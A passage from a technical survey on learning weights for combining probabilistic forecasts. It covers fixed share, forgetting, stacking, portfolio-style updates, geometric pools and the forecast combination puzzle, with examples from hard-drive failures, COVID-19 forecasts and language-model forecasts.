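*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) proposes learning from the data where to send the shared weight. If the next leader receives a fraction q of it, the penalty for the switch is ln(1/α) + ln(1/q), instead of fixed share's ln(1/α) + ln n. With 1,000 sub-agents, sending a fifth of the shared weight to the right one reduces the second term from 6.9 nats to 1.6, but sending it to the wrong ones makes the penalty larger than fixed share's. Relearning also matters for continuous decisions, where *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that two standard methods learn every segment separately, even when an earlier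 optimum returns.

If the sub-agents learn, the designer has to decide what they should learn from while another sub-agent leads. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, give the example of a forecaster that estimates a frequency from everything it has seen. After 100 wet days, it gives rain a probability of 0.99. After 100 more days, all dry, that probability has fallen to 0.5, which is where the forecaster starts the next wet spell. If it had learned only from the wet spells, it would have started at 0.99.

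"Freezing and Sleeping: Tracking Experts that Learn by Evolving Past Posteriors" distinguishes two ways of shielding a sub-agent from data outside the periods when it is being tracked. A frozen sub-agent resumes exactly where it stopped, while a sleeping one knows that time has passed but not what happened. The paper's algorithms handle both cases with essentially the same guarantee as Bousquet and Warmuth's. However, they need access to the sub-agent's internal workings, because its forecasts alone don't show what it would have forecast after seeing different data.

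### Sub-agents that abstain or arrive late

Some sub-agents make no forecast on some days. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) describes the standard treatment, which is to act as though an absent sub-agent had made the same forecast as the composite agent. This means pooling the forecasts of the sub-agents that are present, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Under log loss, the absent sub-agent's weight then does not change.

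Suppose A and B have weights of 0.4 each, and C, which forecasts only in winter, has 0.2. On a summer day A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.4, so the composite agent forecasts 0.6, as if C didn't exist. If it rains, A's weight rises to 0.533 and B's falls to 0.267, while C keeps its 0.2. Over the days when C forecasts, the composite agent loses at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats more than C, but this guarantee doesn't cover the days when C doesn't forecast. A specialist can therefore influence forecasts only on its own subject, which isn't possible with a single weight applied to every question.

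A sub-agent added partway through needs a starting weight. For example, a forecasting system might add a new model every month, trained on recent data. Mourtada and Maillard treat a new sub-agent as though it had made the same forecasts as the composite agent until it joined. The designer still has to choose how much starting credit to give it relative to the others, which involves a direct tradeoff.

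Suppose C joins A and B on day 100. If all three get equal credit, C enters with a third of the weight, however well A and B have performed. From then on, the composite agent never loses more than ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats relative to C, but giving C this weight adds at most 0.41 nats to its regret against A or B. If newcomers get credit in proportion to 1 divided by the day they arrive, C enters with about 1%. That adds only 0.01 nats to the regret against A or B, but raises the limit on the loss relative to C to 4.6 nats. Further arrivals raise these limits.

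Mourtada and Maillard also combine arrivals with fixed share. Their sharing rate falls as 1/t, so it needs no tuning, and the agent doesn't need to know how many sub-agents will eventually join. The computation per round is proportional to the number of sub-agents present. Switching to a sub-agent that has just arrived adds less to the regret bound than switching to an older one, because the new sub-agent is already given weight when it arrives.

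### Forgetting old losses

A forgetting factor is a simpler way to react to change. Before each update, the composite agent raises every weight to a power λ slightly below one and rescales. This multiplies the log odds between any two sub-agents by λ, so a loss from s days ago counts λ^s as much as a new one. At λ = 0.95, a loss has about half its original effect after two weeks.

In the rain example, A's lead levels off at 6.7 nats with λ = 0.95, and B catches up about 12 days after the climate changes. With λ = 0.99, B takes 44 days. An agent can also use a sliding window, which counts a fixed number of recent days in full and ignores everything earlier.

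Like sharing, forgetting can add regret when nothing changes. Each day it reduces the leader's weight by a factor of at most n^(1−λ), which adds at most (1 − λ) ln n to the regret. For A and B at λ = 0.95, that is up to 13 nats a year. Fixed share at a 1% rate reacts slightly faster in this example and adds at most 1.8 nats a year.

The two methods also differ after a very large mistake. Forgetting puts no lower bound on the weights. If a sub-agent falls 50 nats behind in one day, 27 of those nats still count against it 12 days later at λ = 0.95, and after an infinite loss its weight stays at zero. Under fixed share, its weight is at least α/n the next day.

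We still have to choose how quickly to forget old evidence. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) treats this choice as a tracking problem too. Each sub-agent recommends investments using a different-length window of past data, and the benchmark is the best sequence of windows with a limited number of switches.

### A test on hard-drive failures

Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, tested fixed share on a large data-storage company's records of 504,624 drives and 31,881 failures. The sub-agents were statistical models that forecast how many drives of each type would fail in the next period, given how long the drives ran. One test had 21 forecasters and 34 quarterly rounds, and another had 31 forecasters and nine yearly rounds. After each round, fixed share updated a single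 set of weights using each forecaster's log loss, summed over all the drive types.

The table shows how far each method finished ahead of the best single forecaster in hindsight, in nats.

| Method | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | −3 | −3 |
| Fixed share, rate of 1 divided by the number of rounds | +394 | +518 |
| Fixed share, rate 0.25 | +415 | +522 |
| Fixed share, rate 0.5 | +419 | +525 |
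| Equal weights in every round | +402 | +527 |
| Following the leader | −58 | −408 |
| Best sequence with three switches, in hindsight | +355 | +523 |
| Best forecaster in each round, in hindsight | +491 | +556 |

Bayesian averaging finished about ln n behind the best forecaster, which is the most its guarantee allows. Fixed share did far better, but little of its gain came from tracking. Equal weights that never changed gained 402 of the 419 nats in the quarterly test and had the highest score of any method in the yearly one. The best forecaster did change over time, and nine forecasters were best in at least one quarter. But past scores predicted the next leader poorly, as the results for following the leader show.

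The size of the rounds helps to explain why equal weights did so well. An equal mixture of 21 forecasters gives every outcome at least 1/21 of the probability that the quarter's best forecaster gave it, so it can never lose more than ln 21 ≈ 3 nats to that forecaster. This is small compared with the gaps between forecasters, which are large because each round adds up the scores for many types of drive. The quarter's best forecaster beat the best overall forecaster by an average of 14 nats. With A and B, the same bound is 0.69 nats a day, but the two sub-agents never differ by more than 1.1 nats, so equal weights have no such advantage.

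Updating the weights helped more when Amer and Long gave each type of drive its own set. In the quarterly test, fixed share at a rate of 0.25 finished 161 nats ahead of equal weights, but in the yearly test the best rate finished only 9 nats ahead. The 95% intervals from both fixed share and equal weights contained the actual number of failures in 91% of the quarterly cases, compared with only 82% for the best single forecaster. Amer and Long had used the same years to develop their forecasting models, and they entered their most elaborate models only as single expected counts, without their full range of uncertainty. A stronger single forecaster might have reduced the gains from mixing.

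## Learning the best mixture instead of the best sub-agent

In the hard-drive test, most of the gain came from mixing the forecasters rather than from tracking the best one. Bayes' rule, Hedge and fixed share all update a weight on that sub-agent's own losses, so they can miss a good mixture even when one is available. Stacking instead chooses the weights whose mixture would have predicted the past best. For log loss and a linear pool, it maximises

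Σ ln [w₁p₁(xₜ) + … + wₙpₙ(xₜ)], summed over the past outcomes xₜ.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Wolpert and extends it from single-number predictions to whole distributions. A model usually predicts the data it was fitted to better than it predicts new data, so they score its prediction of each data point after fitting it to the others. Forecasts made before the outcome is known don't need this correction.

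In the rain example with 60% wet days, stacking gives A and B equal weights, whereas Bayes' rule eventually puts nearly all the weight on B. But stacking gives A all the weight after a single wet day, and *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* reports that all the weight often goes to one forecast when the record is short.

### Weight for what the others lack

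*Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) gives a test of whether a second sub-agent should get any weight alongside a first. The test divides the probability the second gave each past outcome by the probability the first gave it, then averages these ratios. The second gets some weight if the average is above one. If 60% of days are wet, B's ratio to A is 0.5 on a wet day and 3 on a dry one, for an average of 1.5. A's average ratio to B is 1.33, so both get weight.

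Bayes' rule depends on the average logarithm of the same ratios, which can be far below zero even when the average ratio is above one. Suppose one sub-agent always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.3, while a second gives it 0.9 half the time and 0.003 the other half. The second loses an average of 1.75 nats more per forecast, so Bayes' rule would quickly push its weight toward zero. But its average ratio is 1.5, and stacking gives it about a quarter of the weight.

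A sub-agent's weight also depends on which other sub-agents are in the pool. In the next example, dry, rainy and snowy days are equally common, and three new sub-agents always make the same forecasts.

| Sub-agent | Dry | Rain | Snow | Expected log loss | Weight if pooled only with D | Weight if all three are pooled | Extra loss if removed from the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.11 | – | 1/3 | 0.001 |
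| E | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.003 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.009 |

E has a better record than F, but when each is paired with D alone, E gets zero weight and F gets a sixth. D already gives dry days too much probability, and E gives them even more. Once F is also in the pool, E becomes useful because it offsets F. Geweke and Amisano proved that a model with positive weight in a pool can drop to zero weight when other models are removed.

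The last column shows that equal weights needn't mean equal contributions. D has the best record by far, but E and F can nearly replace it. The survey *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) likewise warns against reading a model's weight as its contribution to the log score.

Copying a sub-agent doesn't change the stacked forecast, because the copies add no new mixtures. Yao and colleagues tested this with eight bell-curve models centred on 1 to 8, on data with a true centre of 3.4. With 15 data points, adding more copies of the model centred on 4 raised its total Bayesian weight and made the Bayesian forecast worse. The stacked forecast stayed the same apart from numerical noise.

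Geweke and Amisano also applied stacking to six models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, over 7,324 trading days from 1976 to 2005. Some clearly inferior models received positive weights, and the best pools substantially outperformed their best members. They calculated those weights from the whole record, but in the two-model pools, weights recalculated each day from past data alone scored almost as well.

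### Stacking as portfolio selection

An online agent has to choose its weights before it has seen the whole record. Waxman and colleagues showed that this problem is identical to online portfolio selection in finance. Each sub-agent corresponds to a stock, and when outcome x occurs, money in stock i is multiplied by pᵢ(x). If an investor divides their wealth according to the weights, their wealth is multiplied by the linear pool's probability for x. These factors are at most one, so the investor never gains, and the logarithm of their wealth falls by exactly the pool's log loss.

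Bayesian model averaging corresponds to buying the stocks once and never trading. Fixed linear weights correspond to rebalancing every day by selling some of the stock that did better to restore the original proportions. Over the ten days with six wet, an investor who rebalances to equal proportions of A and B ends with two and a half times as much money as one who never trades. Stacking in hindsight finds the proportions that would have earned the most with daily rebalancing.

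The standard simple algorithm is exponentiated gradient. Both it and Bayes' rule use the ratio rᵢ = pᵢ(x) ÷ p(x), the sub-agent's probability for the outcome divided by the pool's:

- Bayes' rule: new wᵢ = wᵢ × rᵢ
- Exponentiated gradient: new wᵢ = wᵢ × exp(ηrᵢ) ÷ (the total over all sub-agents)

The ratio rᵢ measures how fast the pool's log loss would have fallen if sub-agent i had been given more weight. Exponentiated gradient is therefore Hedge with a loss based on each sub-agent's effect on the pool instead of on its own forecast.

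That changes where the weights end up. A wet day doubles the odds on A under Bayes' rule, whatever the current weights are, but under exponentiated gradient the change depends on what the pool was forecasting. The table gives the average daily change in A's log odds when it rains on 60% of days.

| A's current weight | Pool's forecast | Bayes' rule | Exponentiated gradient, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
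| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.024 | +0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.024 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.024 | −0.019 |

Bayes' rule moves the weights towards B from every starting point, while exponentiated gradient moves them towards the equal mixture from either side. With a constant learning rate, the exponentiated gradient weights never settle completely. At η = 0.1, they have a standard deviation of about 0.11 around one half, which adds about 0.004 nats a day to the expected loss, compared with 0.081 for the collapse onto B under Bayes' rule.

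### The price of a harder target

Bayesian averaging keeps its regret against the best sub-agent below a constant. The best mixture is harder to match, and the guaranteed limits on regret against it grow with time. The table gives the order of growth for n sub-agents over T rounds, omitting constant factors. G is a bound on the ratios rᵢ. Most of the figures come from *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022).

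| Rule | Regret against the best mixture | Needs bounded ratios? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging over sub-agents | T | – |
| Exponentiated gradient | G√(T ln n) | Yes |
| Online Newton step | Gn ln T | Yes |
| Soft-Bayes | √(nT ln n) | No |
| Universal portfolio | n ln T | No |

Cover's 1991 universal portfolio averages over all possible mixtures, much as Minka proposed. It has an excellent bound but takes a lot of computation when there are many sub-agents. The online Newton step takes less, and uses the curvature of the loss to set how far it moves in each direction. Its computation per round still grows at least with the square of n.

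The ratios become large when a sub-agent with most of the weight gives a tiny probability to what happens. Suppose A has a weight of 0.99 and gives the outcome a probability of 0.001, while B has a weight of 0.01 and gives it 0.9. The pool's probability is about 0.01, so B's ratio is about 90. Bayes' rule raises B's weight to 0.90. Exponentiated gradient at η = 0.1 normally moves much more slowly than Bayes' rule, but here it multiplies the odds on B by about 8,000 and raises B's weight to 0.99.

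*Soft-Bayes* (2019) analyses a rule that avoids this:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − η + ηrᵢ).

Since wᵢrᵢ is the weight that Bayes' rule would give, Soft-Bayes moves a fraction η of the way from the old weights to the Bayesian ones. No weight can rise by more than η in one round. In the same example, B's weight goes from 0.01 to 0.10.

Another remedy is to bound the ratios directly. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (2026) mentions keeping every weight above 1/G. The pool's probability is then at least 1/G of any sub-agent's, so no ratio can exceed G. A smoothed version of exponentiated gradient adds a small constant to all the probabilities before updating. Its original regret bound grew roughly as T^(3/4), and *Online Self-Concordant and Relatively Smooth Minimization* (2022) later improved it.

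An agent that doesn't know whether one of its sub-agents is right can hedge between the two targets. Waxman and colleagues propose a hybrid with two layers:

1. Run Bayesian averaging and an online stacking rule side by side on the same sub-agents.
2. Treat their two pooled forecasts as the forecasts of two sub-agents, starting with weights of one half each, and combine them by Bayesian averaging.

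The hybrid's regret against the best sub-agent is at most ln n + ln 2, the sum of the usual Bayesian limits for the inner and outer averages. With 15 sub-agents, that is 3.4 nats, compared with 2.7 for the inner average alone. If the stacked forecast does much better, the outer average shifts its weight to that forecast, and the hybrid ends at most 0.69 nats behind it.

### Tests of online stacking

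Waxman and colleagues compared these rules with Bayesian averaging in several settings, mostly with default learning rates. In the regression simulations, they used 1,000 data points to set up the 15 models and 5,000 to update the weights one outcome at a time. When no model was true, exponentiated gradient and the online Newton step ended with weights very close to the best fixed mixture in hindsight. When the true model was present, both rules moved most of the weight to it, so they can also concentrate weight on one model when that predicts best.

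Bayesian averaging did worse in an earlier version of the second simulation, run by Yao and colleagues. They gave the models vague priors for their parameters, and with up to 200 data points, stacking settled on the true model but Bayesian averaging did not. Widening such a prior from a scale of 10 to 100 can cut a model's posterior weight by a factor of about ten, even if its forecasts hardly change. Waxman and colleagues used the first 1,000 points to choose the priors, which probably helped Bayesian averaging in their version.

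Their other tests used more realistic data:

- **Handwritten digits.** Small neural networks, differing in their prior variance, classified images from the MNIST collection while learning from them.
- **Share prices.** Eight volatility models forecast the S&P 500's daily returns from 2015 to 2020. A second run used 100 models.
- **Robot arms.** Five regression models, each assuming a different speed of change, predicted data whose conditions shifted over time. The SARCOS data came from a simulated arm and the Kuka data from a real one.

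The table gives the median of the average log score, which is the negative of the log loss, so higher is better. The discounted Newton step gradually reduces the influence of older information.

| Rule | Digits | Shares, 8 models | Shares, 100 models | SARCOS | Kuka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | −0.932 | 3.040 | 3.44 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Exponentiated gradient | −0.850 | 3.249 | 3.46 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
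| Soft-Bayes | −0.847 | 3.296 | 3.31 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Online Newton step | −0.860 | 3.300 | 3.46 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Discounted Newton step | – | – | – | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | −0.843 | 3.296 | – | 0.80 | 0.66 |

On the digits, switching from Bayesian averaging to exponentiated gradient raised the typical probability assigned to the correct digit from about 0.39 to 0.43. On share prices, the advantage shrank from 0.21 nats a day with eight models to 0.02 with 100. A larger collection probably contains a better single model, which leaves less to gain from mixing. With 100 models, Soft-Bayes did worse than Bayesian averaging. Waxman and colleagues attribute this to the short run of roughly 1,000 days, since protecting against tiny probabilities slows learning.

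Exponentiated gradient was so unstable on the robot data that they had to use the smoothed version, and it still did worse than Bayesian averaging on the Kuka data. The discounted Newton step beat even the best fixed mixture there. But Bayesian averaging with a forgetting factor of 0.9 did better, at 0.75, so tracking change mattered at least as much as learning a mixture.

The learning rate mattered mainly at the extremes. At η = 1, exponentiated gradient scored −1.012 on the digits and 2.776 on the eight share-price models, worse than Bayesian averaging on both. The evidence is fairly consistent that online stacking beats Bayesian averaging when every model is wrong. But the comparison didn't include equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the weights and how much from not putting nearly all the weight on one model.

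### Learning the weights of a geometric pool

The weights of a geometric pool are harder to learn because any sub-agent with positive weight can pull the pooled probability of an outcome close to zero by giving that outcome a probability close enough to zero. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that no rule can succeed against an unrestricted adversary. The agent must choose its weights before seeing the forecasts, since otherwise it could pick weights that imitate another pooling formula.

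Suppose there are two sub-agents and T rounds. The adversary picks a sub-agent with a weight of at least one half and makes it assign probability e^(−T) to the outcome of the first round. The other sub-agent assigns that outcome 1/2. With equal weights and T = 100, the geometric pool loses about 50 nats, compared with 1.4 for a linear pool. In every later round, the other sub-agent assigns probability one to the actual outcome, so the composite agent can never make up the loss. Its regret is therefore at least about T/2, however it updates the weights.

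Neyman and Roughgarden make the problem solvable by assuming that the sub-agents are calibrated. When a calibrated sub-agent gives an outcome a 10% chance, that outcome happens 10% of the time. The adversary can still choose how the forecasts relate to one another, but chance then determines the forecasts and the outcome. With n possible outcomes, a calibrated sub-agent gives the actual outcome a probability of ε or less at most a fraction nε of the time, so disasters like the one in the example become too rare to matter. If the possible outcomes are rain and no rain, for instance, the sub-agent gives the actual outcome a probability below 0.001 on at most 0.2% of days.

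A and B aren't calibrated if it rains on 60% of days. The result still covers them, because it also holds when no sub-agent understates an outcome's chance by more than a constant factor. A gives dry days half their true probability, and B gives wet days two-thirds of theirs.

The algorithm is a form of online mirror descent, the family that includes exponentiated gradient. After each outcome x, it does two things:

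1. For each sub-agent, it calculates gᵢ, the sub-agent's log loss on x minus the log loss that the pooled forecast expected it to have.
2. It chooses new weights that satisfy (new wᵢ)^(α−1) = wᵢ^(α−1) + ηgᵢ + c, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2, and c is whatever makes the weights sum to one.

With equal weights on A and B, the geometric pool forecasts a 0.62 chance of rain, and A's expected loss under that forecast is 0.75 nats. On a wet day A loses only 0.22, so its g is −0.53 and its weight rises. B loses 0.92, more than the expected 0.76, so its weight falls. The weight changes average to zero when each sub-agent's average loss equals its expected loss under the pool's forecast. If it rains on 60% of days, this happens when A's weight is 0.45, which makes the pool's forecast exactly 0.6.

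The unusual powers in step 2 stop weights from shrinking too fast. Steady bad results shrink a weight exponentially under an exponential update, but only as a power of the accumulated g when α = 1/4. A sub-agent that becomes useful later can therefore regain weight.

The expected regret against the best geometric weights in hindsight is of order √T log T, so the regret per round goes to zero. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no mirror descent rule with a constant step size can do better than order √T. But the constants in the proof are so large that, with two sub-agents, two outcomes and α = 1/4, the main bound falls below one nat a round only after about a billion rounds. The theorem shows that learning is possible, but it guarantees little about performance in a run of ordinary length.

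For continuous quantities such as temperature, calculating the pool's log loss can be hard because the rescaling constant changes with the weights. Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) avoid the constant in *Locking and Quacking* by using the Hyvärinen score, which depends only on the slope and curvature of the log probability density. In simulations with two models and 200 training points, their stacked geometric pool was among the best of six methods whether both, one or neither of the models was right. The Hyvärinen score doesn't work for discrete outcomes such as rain or no rain.

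One can also put a prior on the geometric weights and update it by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to four experts' opinions about a unit's chance of survival. After nine survivals in ten trials, the average weights were 0.27, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.18, almost the same as those from Bayesian model averaging. In another example with three experts, the weights remained very uncertain even after 10,000 trials. The experts were all judging one fixed success rate, so more trials gave a more precise estimate of that rate but no further test of the experts. An expert with a very narrow distribution could also dominate the pool, even without a large weight.

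### Which sub-agents keep their weight

At the best linear weights, every sub-agent with positive weight has an average ratio rᵢ of one, and no sub-agent has an average above one. Several sub-agents can therefore keep positive weight indefinitely, even if their records aren't equally good, as D, E and F show.

If one sub-agent has the true distribution q, it still ends up with nearly all the weight. The average ratio of any other forecast to q is Σ q(x) × pᵢ(x) ÷ q(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) = 1, so no other sub-agent passes Geweke and Amisano's test. But 1 is exactly the test's threshold, so the others lose weight more slowly as their weights shrink. If it rains on 80% of days, exponentiated gradient at η = 0.1 leaves B with a weight of about 0.01 after 1,000 days, ignoring random variation. That weight adds only about 0.00005 nats a day to the loss. Bayes' rule would leave B with a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

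A sub-agent with a good record may still get no weight in a stacked pool. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and a new sub-agent that always forecasts 0.5 joins A and B. Its forecasts are closer to the truth than A's or B's, so Bayes' rule would eventually give it all the weight. But an equal mixture of A and B already forecasts exactly 0.6, so a stacked pool doesn't need the new sub-agent.

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model with the betting market on 2,660 Italian football matches. The model had a log loss of 0.986, compared with 0.962 for the market and 1.085 for a forecast based on past frequencies, so it achieved about 80% of the market's improvement over the frequencies. Adding the model to the market forecast in a geometric pool with fitted weights left the log loss at 0.962.

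## Learned weights against equal weights in forecasting practice

A simple alternative to learning weights is to give every sub-agent the same weight and never change it. Economists have compared the two approaches for decades, and the simple average often forecasts better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits the name "forecast combination puzzle" to Stock and Watson, who used it in 2004 for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones. The finding is puzzling because a learning rule could always produce equal weights, so one might expect it to do at least as well.

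Most of this research combines single numbers, such as forecasts of next quarter's inflation, and scores them by squared error. For an unbiased forecast, the expected squared error is the variance of its errors.

### The cost of estimating a weight

Suppose G and H make unbiased forecasts of inflation, and their errors are independent. G's errors have a variance of 1 and H's have a variance of 1.2. If G has weight w, the combined forecast has an error variance of

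w² + 1.2(1 − w)².

Equal weights give a variance of 0.550. The ideal weight on G is 1.2 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.545, which lowers the variance only to 0.545. Averaging the two forecasts equally removes 0.45 from G's variance, and using the ideal weights removes another 0.005.

The composite agent doesn't know the ideal weight, so it has to estimate it from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual derivation of ideal weights treats them as fixed numbers and ignores this step. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, it adds the following amount to the error variance:

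(variance of the weight) × (variance of the difference between the two forecasts).

The second factor is 2.2 here, so a weight with a standard deviation of 0.045 adds about 0.0045 and cancels the whole gain. The ideal weight is also 0.045 away from 0.5, so equal weights are always off by that amount, and a learned weight does better only if its typical error is smaller.

If the errors follow a bell curve and the agent weights each forecaster by the inverse of its average squared error, the agent needs about 120 past forecasts to do as well as it would with equal weights. For quarterly inflation, that is 30 years. The agent would need about 440 forecasts if H's variance were 1.1, and about 23 if it were 1.5.

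The table compares this case with one in which H is much worse than G.

| Error variances of G and H | Equal weights | Ideal weights | Weights learned from 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

In the second row, equal weights do worse than G alone. Twenty forecasts are enough to get most of the possible gain, as long as G stays better than H.

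Log loss involves the same tradeoff. If it rains on 62% of days, the ideal weight on A is 0.55, and equal weights lose only 0.0008 nats a day more than the ideal. Stacked weights based on the past T days lose about 1/(2T) nats a day more than the ideal, so they need about 600 days to match equal weights. If it rains on 80% of days, equal weights lose 0.0915 nats a day more, and stacking does better on average after a single day.

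### Correlated errors

Forecasters who use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The ideal weights depend on the correlation between their errors, which must also be estimated. Suppose G and H have error variances of 1 and 1.2 as before, but their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The ideal weight on G is now 0.94. An estimate of this weight from 20 past forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can easily fall below zero or above one. Combining the forecasts with estimated weights gives an average error variance of about 1.05, compared with 1.043 for equal weights.

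An agent that ignores the correlation and uses only each forecaster's squared errors gets a variance of about 1.035. Its weight on G is too low, at around 0.55, but varies little. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. Using simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies, they attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a limited record. In this example, though, G alone has a variance of 1.00, so combining the forecasts doesn't help much whatever the method.

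### Differences too small to measure

Smith and Wallis also concluded that the simple average's advantage was too small to matter in practice in one of Stock and Watson's examples. Such small differences are hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that variation in the forecasters' own errors can be much larger than the effect of even a large difference in the weights. In the example with independent errors and variances of 1 and 1.2, an agent that knew the ideal weights exactly would need about 1,900 forecasts before its average advantage over equal weights reached two standard errors.

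That paper also finds that, to a first approximation, estimating the weights adds no variability to the usual test statistic. This is compatible with the result of Claeskens and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because the two results concern different quantities. After 1,000 forecasts, estimating the weight adds only about 0.0005 to the error variance, while the measured average squared error has a standard error of about 0.025. The added error is therefore too small to detect even in a long record, as is most of the possible gain.

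*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists two causes that economists have proposed for the puzzle besides estimation error. The economy may change, so that weights that worked in the past no longer do. Or all the forecasts may be weak, which makes the ideal weights nearly equal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that estimation error is most likely to cancel the gain from learned weights when the ideal weights are close to equal.

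### Epidemic forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested learned weights in real time. Every week it collected many teams' forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead and combined them into a forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes two years of experiments with ways of combining the forecasts.

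Their main method for learning weights had three steps each week:

1. Score every forecaster over the past 12 weeks, relative to a simple baseline that projects the latest count forward.
2. Keep the ten best.
3. Make each one's weight proportional to exp(−θ × its relative score), where a lower score is better.

This is Hedge's formula with a sliding window, and θ acts as the learning rate. Every week, Ray and colleagues reset θ to the value that would have given the combination its best score over the window. Setting θ to zero would have given the ten equal weights. The teams submitted quantiles, such as the number of deaths they thought the true count had a 90% chance of staying below. Ray and colleagues combined the teams' values for each quantile separately, using either a weighted mean or a weighted median. For most of the period, the Hub's official forecast was an equally weighted median.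 In November 2021 it switched to learned weights, but only for deaths.

They developed the methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, then fixed their choices and tested the methods on new forecasts until March 2022. They also tested them on European forecasts. The table shows whether learned weights or an equally weighted median of all the forecasters scored better on average.

| Forecasts | Development phase | Test phase |
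|---|---|---|
| US deaths | Learned | Learned |
| US cases | Learned | Equal |
| European deaths | – | Equal |
| European cases | – | Equal |

In the test phase, the learned median's average score for US cases was about 2,400 cases worse than the equally weighted median's. The development-phase results alone would have supported using learned weights for US cases.

Ray and colleagues think the difference between cases and deaths came mainly from how stable the forecasters' performance was. Rising cases give advance warning of deaths, and a few teams used this information well throughout. The learned combination gave those teams more weight and beat the equally weighted median nearly every week.

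Cases have no such warning sign. In July 2021, only one forecaster predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. For a time it had by far the best score, so the learned combination raised its weight. But it kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Something similar happened with another forecaster during the Omicron wave in January 2022. The best weights in hindsight were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so even a perfect estimate of last month's best weights would have been of little use.

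In Europe, about half of the teams covered only a few countries, so keeping the ten best forecasters overall also left many countries with only a few forecasts to combine.

### Language-model forecasts

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested learned weights on 70 language models' forecasts from ForecastBench, which collects forecasts of real events before the outcomes are known. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its models had answered, and studied 1,121 pairs. For each pair, they learned two coefficients from half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

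| Result on the test questions | Learned linear combination | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Brier score than the other method | 949 pairs | 172 pairs or fewer |
| At least as good as both models in the pair | 96% of pairs | 66% of pairs |
| At least as good as the group's best single model, which was never in the pair | 28% of pairs | 6% of pairs |

These results favour learning much more clearly than the economic studies do. Conditions were good for learning, with at least about 500 training questions and only two numbers to learn. A pair also can't average away one bad forecaster as a larger group can.

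The coefficients aren't quite weights, because they needn't sum to one. In one group, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a coefficient of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23, so if both models forecast 50%, the combined forecast was 34%. The coefficients corrected for forecasts that were too high as well as setting each model's relative influence. In the five groups where the best pair beat the best single model most clearly, the coefficients summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. In each of nine further groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, the best pair's coefficients summed to less than 0.8.

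Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting individual models could explain the gains. The best corrected single model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. This shows that combining the models helped, but it doesn't show that unequal weights helped. A fairer comparison would have been with the simple average multiplied by one learned constant.

The test also provides little evidence about whether skill lasts. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, so the training and test questions came from the same months. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, by contrast, always used its weights to forecast the future.

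### When a track record is worth using

Whether a record is long enough to learn weights from depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared language models' forecasts of 104 football matches. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Weights learned from such a record would mostly reflect luck. Equal weights improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models made nearly the same forecasts.

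Human experts often have even shorter records. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, had ten groups of four people give probabilities for 20 questions of each of two types. Equally weighted averages of probabilities given without discussion generally scored about as well as probabilities given after discussion. With only 20 answers per person on each type, only large differences in skill would have been worth learning. The Classical Model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions, has the same problem when the test is short.

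Correlation affects which sub-agents deserve extra weight. For squared error, an equally weighted average satisfies an exact identity:

error of the average = average error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

On a wet day, A's squared error is 0.04 and B's is 0.36, for an average of 0.20. Their forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 are each 0.2 from the pooled forecast of 0.6, so the last term is 0.04. Subtracting this from 0.20 gives the pooled forecast's squared error, 0.16. A sub-agent can therefore improve the pool by being accurate or by disagreeing with the others.

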